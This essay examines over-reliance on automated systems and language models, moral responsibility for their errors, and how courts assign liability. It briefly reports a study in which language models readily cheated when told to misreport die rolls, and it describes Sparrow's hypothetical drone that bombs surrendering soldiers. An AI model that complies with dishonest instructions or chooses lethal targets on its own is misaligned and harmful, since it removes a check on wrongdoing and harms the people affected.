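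*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) reports an experiment with 308 people in which a language model's explanations increased reliance on right and wrong answers alike. People relied less on wrong answers when the answers came with sources or when the explanations contradicted themselves. Readers can check sources and notice contradictions without already knowing the subject. Sources help only if they exist and somebody opens them, as Deloitte's report showed.

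### Stated uncertainty

Unlike a general warning, a system that expresses doubt about particular answers can give users a reason to check some answers and not others. In "*I'm Not Sure, But...*" (2024), Kim and colleagues gave 404 people medical questions and answers from a fictional AI search engine. When the answers expressed doubt in the first person, as in the title, participants agreed with the system less often and got more questions right. They seem to have improved because they followed fewer wrong answers, though they still followed some. Impersonal doubt ("It's not clear, but...") had weaker effects that could have been due to chance.

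In the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, participants who saw a percentage whenever the AI was unsure did no better than those who saw only the explanation.

Statements of uncertainty are useful to the extent that they match a model's errors. If a model hedges equally on right and wrong answers, its hedges are only a general warning, and users who heed them will reject good advice. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers and colleagues, 2025) found that people overestimated how accurate language models' answers were, and that longer explanations made people more confident without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. People's judgements were more accurate when the wording matched the model's own level of confidence. The study measured what people believed about the answers rather than what they did with them, and the models it used are now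 old.

### Training with failures and practice without the aid

Instructors can make the system fail on purpose during training. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, had 24 people run a simulated process plant with an aid that diagnosed faults. Those who had seen wrong diagnoses in training later checked more of the evidence before accepting a diagnosis, though most still didn't check all of it.

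Experiencing a failure seems to make people more careful than a warning does, but only about that kind of failure. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey used a similar simulation, also with 24 people. Some experienced alarms that failed to go off, while the others heard only that failures might occur. The first group monitored the plant better and made fewer omission errors, but they checked the aid's diagnoses no more than the others did and made just as many commission errors.

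Seeing failures during training can also discourage people from using a good system. Romeo and Conti cite an experiment by Nourani and colleagues in which people who saw a system's weaknesses first made fewer errors but underestimated what it could do. Training that shows typical failures and successes in roughly their real proportions should make people less likely to underestimate the system.

No comparable test with current language models seems to exist. The trial in Pakistan included only doctors trained to use AI, so it can't show how much the training helped.

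Regular practice without the aid is meant to preserve people's ability to notice a problem and take over. It doesn't directly make them reject a wrong recommendation. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration warned airlines that continuous use of automated flight systems could weaken pilots' ability to recover an aircraft quickly, and encouraged them to give pilots chances to fly by hand when the workload is low.

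The benefit of manual flying practice depends on which skills pilots practise. Casner and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and varied how much automation they had. The pilots still handled the controls well, even if they seldom flew by hand. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising failed instruments. Flying a clear-weather approach by hand would give little practice in those skills, and the crew of Flight 447 needed to recognise what had failed. Nobody seems to have tested whether scheduled work without AI has a similar benefit for people who use language models.

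### Accountability and what people answer for

In Skitka's 1999 experiment, students who said the aid had let them hand over responsibility for the gauges made more errors of both kinds. They said this in a questionnaire after the task, so some may have been describing how they had behaved rather than why. But if people check less because they feel the machine has taken over the job, making them responsible for it again might help.

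Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) tested whether holding people accountable reduces over-reliance in *Accountability and Automation Bias*. Students flew the same kind of simulation with the same kind of imperfect aid. Some expected to have to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Others expected to have to justify only something narrower, such as how quickly they responded or how well they kept the aircraft on target. The rest did not expect to have to justify their performance.

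Students held accountable for overall performance or accuracy made fewer omission and commission errors than students who were not. The narrower kinds of accountability did not reduce these errors.

The likely reason is that people put their effort into whatever they will have to explain. A student who must account for her steering watches the target and gives the gauges only the attention she has left. A student who must account for her speed does best by immediately following the aid's recommendation, since looking at a gauge takes time. She has a reason to check the gauges only if she must account for her accuracy or for everything.

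Under the checking rule, accountability and time pressure change when checking is worthwhile, even if the system and the operator's skill stay the same. In the earlier example, an error costs the operator 500, a check costs her 20, and checking is worthwhile above an error rate of 5 per cent. If she will also have to explain any error, and would pay 200 to avoid that, an error costs her 700 and the threshold falls to about 3.6 per cent. If instead her manager complains about slow work, so that a check costs her 30, the threshold rises to 7.5 per cent.

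An organisation can increase reliance on a system without telling anyone to trust it, by requiring reasons only when people reject its recommendations. According to the Justice Department, property managers using RealPage had to justify refusing a recommended rent but not accepting one. Requiring reasons only for acceptance would presumably make people rely on the system too little. Reviewing a random sample of all decisions, including both acceptances and refusals, would give people no reason to favour either.

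Later evidence is limited and mixed. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* (2017), Shah and Bliss gave 52 students a simulated combat task with an aid that was right 60 or 80 per cent of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, unless they were held accountable.

Professionals may respond less to being held accountable. In a 1998 experiment with airline pilots, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that imposing accountability did not significantly change performance, perhaps because pilots already feel so accountable that an experimenter can add little. When the researchers looked back at the data, they found that pilots who said they felt accountable anyway were more likely to double-check the automation and made fewer errors. This is only a correlation, since a conscientious pilot may both feel accountable and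 check more.

Telling people that they are responsible may not be enough. In Kupfer and colleagues' study of job candidates, stressing responsibility for the decision had no significant effect on how hard people checked. *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure* (Wilkins, 2019) treats responsibility as an obligation and accountability as being ready to explain oneself to somebody. Being told of an obligation, as Kupfer's participants were, is different from expecting an interview about what one has done. That might explain the different results, but so might the different tasks.

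Lerner and Tetlock's 1999 review of research on accountability in general found that it makes people think harder mainly when they know before deciding that they will be held accountable, and don't know what their audience wants to hear. An employee who knows that her manager likes the software can satisfy him by agreeing with it. It also helps if the audience cares about accuracy and about how the employee reached the decision. Wilkins also points out that nobody knows how long the effects last, because most experiments are short.

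Accountability also can't help people who have no means of checking. Subpostmasters had a strong reason to find the faults in Horizon but couldn't see the error logs, so holding them accountable only made them pay for its errors.

No test from 2025 or 2026 seems to have varied what users of a current language model are held accountable for. The closest evidence comes from Shaw and Nave, where reward and feedback made participants reject more of the chatbot's errors, but being paid for a right answer is different from having to justify it.

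### The measures compared

| Measure | Wrong advice followed, or problems missed | Right advice rejected | Tests with language models, 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General warning | Remains common | Little evidence | None found |
| Explaining the kinds of error | Fewer commission errors, same omission errors | Not measured | None found |
| Answering first and other forcing | Less wrong advice followed | Probably slightly more | Reviewing AI writing plans |
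| Explanations | Less if they make checking cheap, otherwise often more | Usually less | More reliance on right and wrong answers; sources helped |
| Stated uncertainty | Less, if the doubt matches the errors | More, if it doesn't | Beliefs only |
| Failures in training | More checking of whatever failed | Possibly more | None found |
| Practice without the aid | Little direct evidence | Little direct evidence | None found |
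| Accountability for accuracy or overall performance | Fewer errors of both kinds among students, unclear among professionals | Little evidence | None found |

The column on right advice has the most gaps, and an employer can fill some of them for its own staff. Anthropic planted a single dangerous command, but an employer could plant a mixture of recommendations it already knows to be right or wrong, both before and after it introduces a measure, and count how often staff accept wrong ones and reject right ones. The wrong recommendations would have to be rare, because staff who start to expect planted errors will check more than they usually do.

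## Who is morally responsible, and who gets blamed

Students made fewer errors when they had to answer for the accuracy of their decisions, but a measure that makes people careful isn't necessarily fair. For example, an employer could probably get its staff to check more by firing one at random after every mistake. Whether a person deserves blame is a separate question, and someone who relied on an automated system often has at least a partial excuse.

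### Control and knowledge

Philosophers usually hold that someone can be blamed for a harm only if she had enough control over what happened and knew what she was doing, or was in a position to find out. For example, a driver whose brakes fail without warning lacks control, and a nurse who gives a patient the wrong drug because the pharmacy mislabelled the bottle lacks knowledge.

Reliance on automated systems weakens both conditions for moral responsibility, knowledge and control. A person who acts on a system's output usually doesn't know how the system produced it, and a person who lets the system act may have no time to step in. The two conditions also depend on each other. The co-pilots of Flight 447 had working controls, but they understood too little of what was happening to use them well.

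Ignorance excuses someone only if they couldn't reasonably have been expected to know better. The checking rule gives a rough test of this, provided that the loss includes other people's losses. In the earlier example, the operator sensibly skipped a check that would have cost her 20 and saved her only 16 on average. If each error also causes a stranger four times her own loss, the check prevents an average combined loss of 80. Checking still isn't worth it for her, but if she skips it, her ignorance of the error is her own fault.

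A person can also know that a system is wrong in one of every hundred cases without knowing that it is wrong in the one at hand. Much of the philosophical argument about automated systems concerns whether that general knowledge is enough to make the person responsible for the particular error.

### The responsibility gap

In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) argues that some machines cause harms for which nobody is to blame. He begins with ordinary machines, which the operator controls because she knows from the manual what they will do. She is therefore responsible as long as the machine behaves as described, and the manufacturer is responsible if it doesn't. For example, someone who burns down her house with a candle is to blame for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is to blame.

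Matthias thinks that machines that learn break this arrangement. His argument has five steps:

1. It is fair to blame a person for what a machine does only if she could predict and control it.
2. A machine that keeps learning while in use changes the rules it works by, so its maker can't predict what it will do in a given situation.
3. The operator often can't supervise it, because it has information she lacks or works too fast for her.
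4. Society won't give up such machines, because simpler ones can't do the same work.
5. Such machines will therefore do some harm for which it is unfair to blame anyone.

One of his examples is a lift system in an office tower that learns where people are likely to be waiting. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The maker can show that the learning method works well overall, but trial and error necessarily includes errors, and nobody could have predicted this one. Another example is a system that diagnoses lung cancer. Requiring a senior pathologist to confirm each diagnosis would restore human control, but the system is meant for places that don't have one.

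The argument depends mostly on its first step. Matthias considers the possibility that the maker knows the machine's error rate, but dismisses it in a footnote because a statistic doesn't guarantee that any particular ride will go well. But people are often to blame for taking a risk even if they couldn't tell how it would turn out, as when a man fires a gun into a crowd without knowing whom he will hit.

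The second step is less important than it looks, because the argument also applies to some machines that have stopped learning. Many current language models don't learn from their users as they run, yet nobody can predict everything they will write. Vallor and Vierkant (2024), in *Find the Gap*, attribute such unpredictability to the opacity of large models, the randomness in their outputs and their complicated interactions with their surroundings.

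In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) makes a related argument about weapons. He imagines an uncrewed aircraft whose AI deliberately bombs soldiers trying to surrender, perhaps because it has calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would be charged with a war crime, and Sparrow asks who should be charged when the AI does it.

The programmers may have warned the army that the weapon could choose the wrong target. More importantly, an autonomous system can make choices that they neither predicted nor encouraged, so blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown-up children do. The commanding officer accepts a risk by sending the weapon out, just as an officer who orders artillery fire does. Sparrow accepts that comparison for the weapons of 2007, but thinks blaming the officer becomes unfair once a weapon really selects its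 own targets. He also rules out blaming the machine, because punishment has to make the offender suffer and he doesn't expect machines to be able to suffer in the foreseeable future.

Sparrow adds the premise that in a just war someone must be answerable for every death, because enemies are owed at least that much respect. If nobody can be, using the weapon is wrong. He compares the weapon to an army of child soldiers, who make too many of their own decisions for a commander to control them but are too young to bear the blame.

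The argument is weakest in the case of the officer, who decides whether to launch the weapon and knows that it may choose badly, even though he may not control what it attacks. In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens suggest that a person of high enough standing could accept responsibility in advance for whatever the machine does, an arrangement they call a "blank check". This would give the victims' families someone to hold to account, but it probably would not make that person blameworthy, since people can volunteer to take the blame for things that weren't their fault.

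Another of Sparrow's examples is closer to everyday reliance on automation. A fighter pilot has seconds to decide whether to fire, and software turns his radar data into icons marked as friend or foe. The pilot has the final say, as most rules on human oversight would require. But his decision depends on the icons being correct, so he may fire on a friendly aircraft if the software marks it as hostile.

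### Tracing responsibility back to an earlier choice

The most obvious reply to Matthias, as Vallor and Vierkant put it, is that the people who deployed the system are responsible because they knew it was unpredictable and chose to use it anyway. A drunk driver may be unable to control his car when he hits someone, but he could have chosen not to drink. Similarly, a company that lets a program send debt notices without review can't excuse a false notice by saying nobody had seen it.

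Tracing harm back to an earlier choice works well if that choice was a bad one. Suppose instead that a hospital adopts an AI tool that misses 2 cancers in every 100, where its radiologists used to miss 4. Some of the patients whose cancers the tool misses may have had them found by a radiologist. Those patients have been harmed, but tracing the harm back leads only to a decision that the hospital was right to make.

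The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci thinks that people who delegate a decision keep all their responsibility for the result, although others may come to share it. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (Danaher, 2022) adapts an example from him in which hospital managers let a machine decide how to divide a budget. The managers would have been responsible for the result if they had divided the budget themselves, and Di Nucci sees no reason why delegating should change that. Danaher replies that a decision to delegate can be blameless even if the choice that follows is not, as when two parties sensibly take a dispute to an arbitrator who then decides it badly.

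They disagree partly because "responsible" can mean several things. The hospital with the cancer tool may not deserve blame, but may still have to explain what happened, pay compensation and try to prevent it from happening again. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci made this point in 2021 by dividing the responsibility gap into four kinds. The last column of the table applies their division to the hospital.

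| Gap | What is missing | In the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Somebody whom it is fair to blame | The tool misses a tumour although everyone acted sensibly |
| Moral accountability | Somebody who can explain the decision to those it affects | The doctor can't tell her patient why the tool passed the scan as clear |
| Public accountability | A public body that can explain itself to citizens | The health service can't show how the tool reaches its results |
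| Active responsibility | People who see preventing harm as their job and are able to do it | Developers, managers and doctors each expect the others to watch for errors |

Matthias's argument is mainly about culpability. The other three gaps can exist even when many people are to blame and the machine doesn't learn. The Post Office scandal involved a conventional accounting system, and people there knew or should have known about its faults. Subpostmasters still couldn't get an explanation for their shortfalls, and each department assumed that another had checked.

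The division also shows that no single remedy will fill every gap. The patient could receive money from a compensation fund and still not know why the tool missed her tumour. A better explanation might help her understand the error without making anybody responsible for preventing the next one.

Some recent writers go further and doubt that the problem is too little responsibility. Kiener (2025) argues that AI leads to an abundance of responsibility, in which many people are responsible for the same harm. Llorca Albareda (2025) argues in *Uncovering the gap* that the gap reduces to the older problems of collective agency and of "many hands", in which so many people contribute to a result that it is hard to hold any one of them responsible. Both descriptions fit Horizon and Robodebt better than Matthias's example of the lifts does.

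### Tigard's denial and Danaher's welcome

Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that technology creates a responsibility gap. Danaher summarises the argument as a dilemma. If responsibility for the harm can be traced to a person, there is no gap. If it can't, and a machine isn't something anyone can sensibly blame, then nobody was ever a fitting target for blame and it is a mistake to demand one, as it would be after a lightning strike.

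Tigard also points out that people already have ways of dealing with harm done by those who can't answer for it. The owner of a dog that bites has to train it, muzzle it or keep it indoors, whether or not anyone thinks the dog is guilty. People could make similar demands about machines and insist that they perform better in future.

His argument addresses the culpability gap better than the others. Unlike lightning, software is made and sold by people who profit from it. A patient harmed by a hospital's software can reasonably ask the hospital why it used the software and what it will change, even if the hospital did nothing wrong.

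Danaher accepts that responsibility gaps exist but thinks some of them are welcome. He is concerned with tragic choices, in which meeting one moral demand means failing another. For example, a doctor may have one ventilator and two patients who will die without it. Whichever patient she treats, she may feel guilty about the other, and that patient's family may blame her.

According to Danaher, people cope with tragic choices in three ways. They can tell themselves that the choice wasn't really tragic, make it and live with the consequences, or pass it to somebody else. Passing it on usually moves the distress to another person. A machine feels no distress, so giving it the choice could spare everyone, but only if people don't insist on finding a human to blame for the result.

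Danaher limits the argument to tragic choices and reliable systems, and cautions that people who hand over too many moral decisions may get worse at making them. He also recognises that organisations could use delegation to avoid blame, and gives the example of Facebook, which blamed a complex algorithm when advertisers turned out to be able to target antisemites. He wants people to discuss openly whether a choice really is tragic before anything is delegated. He also suggests insurance funds to compensate people for unexpected harm.

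Another objection to Danaher is that programming a machine to allocate ventilators could make the choice more painful rather than less, because somebody has to write down how much weight each patient's age or chances should get. He replies that designers can build systems that don't reveal how they weigh such things. This reply is harder to accept, because nobody outside could then tell whether the system made a defensible trade-off or a plain mistake. Robodebt's officials, for example, might have described their work as a painful balance between fairness to claimants and fairness to taxpayers, when the calculation was simply wrong.

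*When to fill responsibility gaps* (Da Silva, 2024) proposes conditions for filling a gap, which include that the harm is more than trivial, addressing it would achieve some good that responsibility is meant to serve, there are reasons to call on a particular person, and nothing else would achieve the same good. Under these conditions, perhaps no one needs to hold the doctor with one ventilator responsible, but the gap should be filled for someone with a false debt, because she needs a person who can cancel it.

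### What is owed to people who depend

All these arguments are about who should answer for a harm, while the political philosopher Robert Goodin starts from the people who could be harmed. Many philosophers have held that people's special duties to particular others come from promises, contracts or roles they have accepted. In *Protecting the Vulnerable* (1985), Goodin argues that this can't explain some of the duties people are surest of. Parents have duties to their child, and a doctor has duties to an unconscious patient she finds, though neither the child nor the patient made an agreement with them.

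Goodin argues that we have a special responsibility to protect other people's interests when those interests are vulnerable to our choices, whether or not we volunteered. The more our choices can affect them, the stronger the responsibility. He is also wary of dependence itself when one side needs something it can get only from the other, who is free to withhold it.

This principle puts much of the responsibility for automated systems on suppliers and deployers. Subpostmasters depended on the Post Office and Fujitsu to find faults in Horizon, since nobody else had the error logs. When an app turns a street into a short cut, the residents are vulnerable to the app's supplier even though they have no contract with it. The principle is mainly about who ought to prevent harm, but it is natural to blame someone afterwards if they had that duty and neglected it.

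Vallor and Vierkant also base responsibility on vulnerability, but on that of both parties. They regard control and knowledge as a distraction, because psychological research suggests that people often lack both in ordinary life, though they acknowledge that some of this research is contested. A doctor who misses a diagnosis may sincerely not know why. Her patient still knows whom to confront, and the doctor's reputation, confidence and livelihood are at stake. The patient's distress may make the doctor more careful with the next case.

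Suppose a patient uploads his test results and an AI system gives the wrong diagnosis. The doctor involved works on a team with engineers and data scientists, and only checks samples of the system's results. Nobody on the team has met the patient, and it is unclear which of them should answer to him. Vallor and Vierkant call this a vulnerability gap. They compare it with a case in which a single doctor invented, built and deployed the system. She would understand its error no better than the team did, but she would obviously be the person to answer for it.

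Somebody needs both the power to change an outcome and a reason to care how it turns out for the person affected, so exposure to a victim's anger isn't enough. Vallor and Vierkant describe an airline help-desk employee whose computer has already rebooked a stranded passenger. She can read out what the screen shows but can't change it. The passenger's anger can make her miserable, but it can't improve anything, because she had no part in the decision. Vallor and Vierkant say large companies and bureaucracies have much the same problem, and they don't yet offer a solution.

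One objection to both accounts is that adults choose to rely on automated systems. Nobody made the Oregon driver follow Google Maps, and someone who uses a convenience knowing it sometimes fails should perhaps accept the failures too. If suppliers had to protect everyone who depends on them from every mistake, they would be responsible even for people who took no care.

Goodin's principle can accommodate much of this objection. How vulnerable a person is depends partly on how easily she can protect herself. The driver could see the barricade, so by then she was hardly vulnerable to the app's mistake. Google therefore owed her less than it owed a driver such as Paxson, who by the troopers' account had no barrier to warn him. The objection fails entirely for people who never chose to rely on a system, such as the families in child-abuse reports. It is also weak where the choice was nominal,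 as it was for subpostmasters, who signed contracts but couldn't run a branch without Horizon.

People who freely choose to rely on a system may not have accepted the errors they had no way to find. In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig argues that a layperson can have good reason to believe something without having the evidence, if she has good reason to think an expert has it. Checking for herself would take years of training, and until then her judgement would be worse than the expert's, so it would be irrational not to defer. Hardwig thinks experts are in the same position, and cites a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done the whole experiment alone.

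If Hardwig is right, it is often unreasonable to tell a patient or a welfare recipient "you should have checked". But his argument applies only to people who had good reason to trust the source. Reasons to trust a human expert might include her qualifications and the fact that colleagues would catch her if she were careless. Someone who consults a chatbot has mostly its track record and what its supplier or their own employer has told them. An organisation that assures people a system is reliable is asking them not to check, so it has a stronger duty to have checked the system itself. Hardwig's argument also doesn't apply to people who miss an error that takes no expertise to see, such as a cited book that doesn't exist.

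### The moral crumple zone

People often blame someone with much less power than the supplier or deployer. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the human operator of an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for a failure, but that this protects the system and the organisation behind it at the operator's expense. One of her cases is Flight 447, after which much of the discussion was about the pilots' errors.

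The death of Elaine Herzberg is the case most often discussed in these terms. On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was testing as a self-driving car hit and killed her as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crossing. Rafaela Vasquez, the operator, sat behind the wheel. Her job was to watch the road and take over if the computer made a mistake.

According to a 2019 report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, but never as a pedestrian, because its designers hadn't allowed for people crossing the road away from a crosswalk. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded its record of her earlier movements, so it failed to predict that she was walking into the car's path.

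With 1.2 seconds left, the system recognised that a collision was imminent. Uber had programmed it to wait a second before reacting in such situations, to prevent sudden braking for false alarms. The system sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before impact. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while the computer was driving.

Vasquez had been looking down for most of the last six seconds before the crash. Her phone was streaming a television programme, though she denied watching it. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or hit her less hard, and it named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause.

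The investigators also criticised Uber's assessment of safety risks, its supervision of operators and its lack of measures against automation complacency, all of which they traced to a poor safety culture. Some months earlier, Uber had stopped putting a second employee in each car. It filmed the operators but seldom looked at the recordings. The other contributing factors listed by the NTSB were Herzberg's crossing where she did and Arizona's weak oversight of such tests.

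Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within weeks of the crash. Prosecutors announced in 2019 that they had found no basis for charging Uber with a crime. In 2020 a grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment in 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

Vasquez is only a partial example of a crumple zone, because she had some control. She could have looked at the road, she knew that this was her job, and the person at risk was a stranger who had no say in the test. The helpline worker who trusted Horizon had far less to go on. But Uber's responsibility doesn't depend on her innocence. Decades of research had shown that people are bad at watching a machine that rarely fails, and the company had left one person to do it alone, without checking whether she did. On the tracing argument, its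 managers made the earlier choices that made a lapse likely and deadly. By Goodin's principle, they also owed Herzberg more than Vasquez did in one respect, since their decisions affected everyone who crossed the path of any of their cars.

### How people blame drivers and their automated cars

The charges in Tempe depended on criminal law and on what prosecutors thought they could prove, so they don't directly show what the public thought. Edmond Awad and colleagues tested ordinary people's judgements in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020). Participants read about fictional crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. Each car had a main driver and a second driver who could override the first, and either could be a person or a machine.

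In one type of case, the main driver was on a safe course and the second driver steered into the pedestrian. Only the second driver made a mistake, and participants blamed that driver more, whether it was the human or the machine. In the other type, the main driver was heading for the pedestrian and the second driver failed to intervene, so both made a mistake. When a person and a machine shared control in these cases, participants blamed the machine less.

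People are therefore willing to blame a machine, but an error by the human seems to reduce that blame. This is a problem for systems with human oversight, because a harmful failure there nearly always includes a person's failure to catch the mistake. Awad and colleagues worry that juries would under-react to faults in automated cars for this reason. Responses to short descriptions may not predict what jurors do after weeks of evidence, though, and in 2025 a Florida jury assigned Tesla a third of the fault for a fatal crash and the driver the rest.

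### Blaming doctors who follow or reject AI advice

Two experiments on medical negligence tested whether agreeing with an AI protects a doctor. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer gave each of 2,000 American adults one of four stories. In each, an AI recommended either standard or unusual treatment, the doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient was harmed.

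When the AI recommended standard treatment, participants judged a doctor who accepted the advice more leniently than one who rejected it. When it recommended unusual treatment, they did not judge a doctor who rejected it and gave standard treatment more leniently than one who accepted it. Following the AI was therefore never clearly riskier for the doctor, and was sometimes safer.

Michael Bernstein and colleagues (2025) asked 1,334 American adults to act as jurors in a lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer. The table shows the approximate share who sided with the patient.

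| What the AI had found | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56% | 65% |
| The AI missed it too | 50% | 64% |
| The AI flagged it and the radiologist overruled it | 73% | 79% |

The radiologist was blamed almost as much when the AI made the same mistake as when she had no AI, but much more when she overruled a correct AI. Some of that extra blame is fair, because the AI's flag gave her a warning that a radiologist without AI would not have had. How much dismissing a flag should count against her depends on how often the AI's flags are false alarms. If 95 of every 100 are, dismissing a doubtful one can be good practice, but if only 5 are, she needs a strong reason.

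Jurors seem to understand this when they have the figures. In the brain-bleed case, the share siding with the patient fell from 73 to about 49 per cent when jurors also learned how often the AI's flags were wrong. In the cancer case, the share fell only from 79 to about 73 per cent.

Both experiments describe only cases that ended badly. They leave out the patient who has an unnecessary biopsy because a radiologist followed a false alarm, and the many patients who avoid one because a radiologist ignored a false alarm. A radiologist who wants to avoid being sued would notice the same imbalance, and might follow flags she believes are wrong. This kind of blame could then cause over-reliance, much as RealPage's rule did by requiring a reason for every refusal.

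### Cheating through a machine

People also seem to judge their own conduct differently when a machine carries it out. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Nils Köbis and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants. In the basic task, participants reported the result of a die roll and earned more for higher numbers, so they could gain by lying.

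About 95 per cent of participants were honest when they reported the rolls themselves, compared with about 75 per cent when they had to give a machine explicit rules for reporting. Others only set a general goal for the machine, somewhere between accuracy and profit, so they could cheat without spelling out the lie. Just 12 to 16 per cent of this group chose complete honesty.

In further studies, participants wrote instructions for either a language model or another person. They didn't always ask for more cheating from the model than from the person, but the models were far more likely than people to cheat completely when told to. A human assistant who refuses acts as a check on the person giving the orders, and delegating to a compliant machine removes that check.

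The experiment measured cheating rather than guilt, so it can't show that participants felt less responsible. Some may have cheated more because they found the slider vaguer or easier to use. Under the moral arguments, they are still fully responsible. A person who sets the machine's goal to profit, knowing that it can reach that goal only by misreporting the rolls, has all the control and knowledge that blame requires, so there is no responsibility gap here, even if lying this way is more comfortable.

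### Where blame departs from responsibility

The moral arguments differ, but none gives a reason to blame someone more for being the last person to touch the system. Control and knowledge matter on most accounts, and organisations usually have more of both than operators do. Vasquez could have prevented one crash by looking up, while Uber could have reduced the risk from all of its test cars by keeping two people in each or by watching its own recordings. Yet participants in Awad's experiment blamed the machine less when a human made an error, and in Tempe only the operator faced charges.

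The public also tends to blame operators only after someone is harmed. Any other operator who looked at a phone that night but met nobody on the road was as careless as Vasquez, yet will never be prosecuted. Philosophers call this moral luck, and they disagree about whether results should affect how much blame a person deserves. But blaming operators only after a death is a poor way to prevent over-reliance, because it leaves most careless behaviour unaddressed and ruins the life of one person who was no worse than the rest.

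Holding the operator morally responsible doesn't have to reduce the company's responsibility, although many people talk as though there were a fixed amount of blame to share out. If two people could each have locked a gate and neither did, each is fully at fault for the escaped bull. Vasquez was at fault for looking away even though Uber had also failed, and her lapse didn't excuse the company. Compensation is different because an injured person should be paid for her loss only once, so somebody has to decide how much each party pays.

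## How courts divide the loss after someone relied on a system

A court deciding who should pay for a loss usually starts with whether the defendant owed the injured person a duty of care. Reliance alone doesn't create that duty. For example, a motorist who follows the car in front because its driver seems to know the way can't sue that driver if they both get lost. The defendant must have done something that made them responsible, such as running a service, giving information, selling a product or taking on professional work.

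The court also considers whether the claimant's reliance was reasonable, meaning whether she was entitled to act on what she had heard or read without checking it. The checking rule used earlier resembles the well-known formula Judge Learned Hand set out in the American case *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). He wrote that failing to take a precaution is negligent if the precaution would have cost less than the probability of an accident times the loss. Judges seldom have figures for this formula, but they often weigh the same factors.

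### Services that people come to rely on

In October 1951 the tug *Navajo* ran aground on Chandeleur Island, off the coast of Louisiana, while towing a barge of fertiliser. The Coast Guard's light there had gone out. Seawater did nearly $63,000 of damage to the cargo. The companies that bore the loss blamed a loose connection and said nobody had checked the light for more than three weeks.

In *Indian Towing Co. v. United States* (1955), the U.S. Supreme Court held by five votes to four that the government could be liable. The Coast Guard had no obligation to run the lighthouse, but once it did and led ships to rely on the light, it had to take care to keep the light working, find out if it failed, and repair it or warn that it was out.

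A service that fails silently can leave people worse off than if it had never existed. A crew who expect a light and see none may conclude that they are far from the island, which is an omission error in the terms used earlier. Without a lighthouse, they would have had to find their position some other way.

The justices were deciding only whether the claim could go ahead, so they assumed the companies' account was true. Most of the opinion concerns whether the law allowed people to sue the government over work that private firms don't do. Justice Reed, dissenting, pointed out that the Coast Guard had told navigators this was an "unwatched light". The majority did not discuss that warning, so the case doesn't settle how much the *Navajo*'s crew should have relied on the light.

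In an earlier case, the Erie Railroad had kept a watchman at a Cleveland crossing for years, although no statute or ordinance required one. Stewart, a passenger in a gas company's truck, knew about the watchman and took his absence as a sign that it was safe to cross. The watchman was inside his hut, or just outside it, and gave no warning until it was too late to avoid the train. According to the Sixth Circuit's *Erie R. Co. v. Stewart* (1930), the trial judge told the jury that the watchman's absence was negligence as a matter of law, and the railway appealed.

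The railway's appeal failed. LexPlug's *Erie R. Co. v. Stewart*, a summary for law students, states that a railway that voluntarily takes a safety precaution must take reasonable care to keep it up once the public relies on it. Under this rule, the railway could have stopped employing a watchman, but it should have told the public first.

The railway's duty depended on Stewart's knowledge of the watchman. The court expressly did not decide what the railway owed to someone without that knowledge. A stranger to the crossing would have had no reason to take the empty road as a sign that it was safe to cross.

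Railway crossing cases also show how far reliance excuses people from looking for themselves. This mattered a great deal because, under a rule common at the time, claimants recovered nothing if their own carelessness had contributed to the accident. The Third Circuit's *Delaware, L. & W. R. v. Welshman* (1915) quotes an earlier decision about drivers who cross after a flagman beckons them or a railway employee raises the gates. Courts can't expect the same strict vigilance from them as from someone who crosses on his own judgement. But raising the gates did not make the railway an insurer or solely responsible for the driver's safety.

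A missing warning can have a similar effect. In *Erie R. v. Firth*, the judges would not call a driver careless for crossing after the watchman's silence led him to think it was safe. In Stewart's case, the judges left the question of carelessness to the jury. Someone who relies on a warning system must therefore still look, but she may look less carefully than she otherwise would.

### Information and advice

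Courts were slower to award damages for purely financial losses caused by careless words than for physical harm, partly because words can spread to any number of people. The leading English case is *Hedley Byrne v Heller*, reported in 1964. An advertising agency was about to commit its own money on behalf of a client, so it asked the client's bankers, through its own bank, whether the client was creditworthy. The bankers gave a favourable answer, the client went into liquidation, and the agency lost about £17,000.

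The House of Lords held that a person can owe a duty of care for what he says even without a contract. Roughly, he must have special skill or knowledge, take responsibility for the answer, and know or have reason to know that the other person will rely on it. The agency still lost, because the bankers had given their answer "without responsibility".

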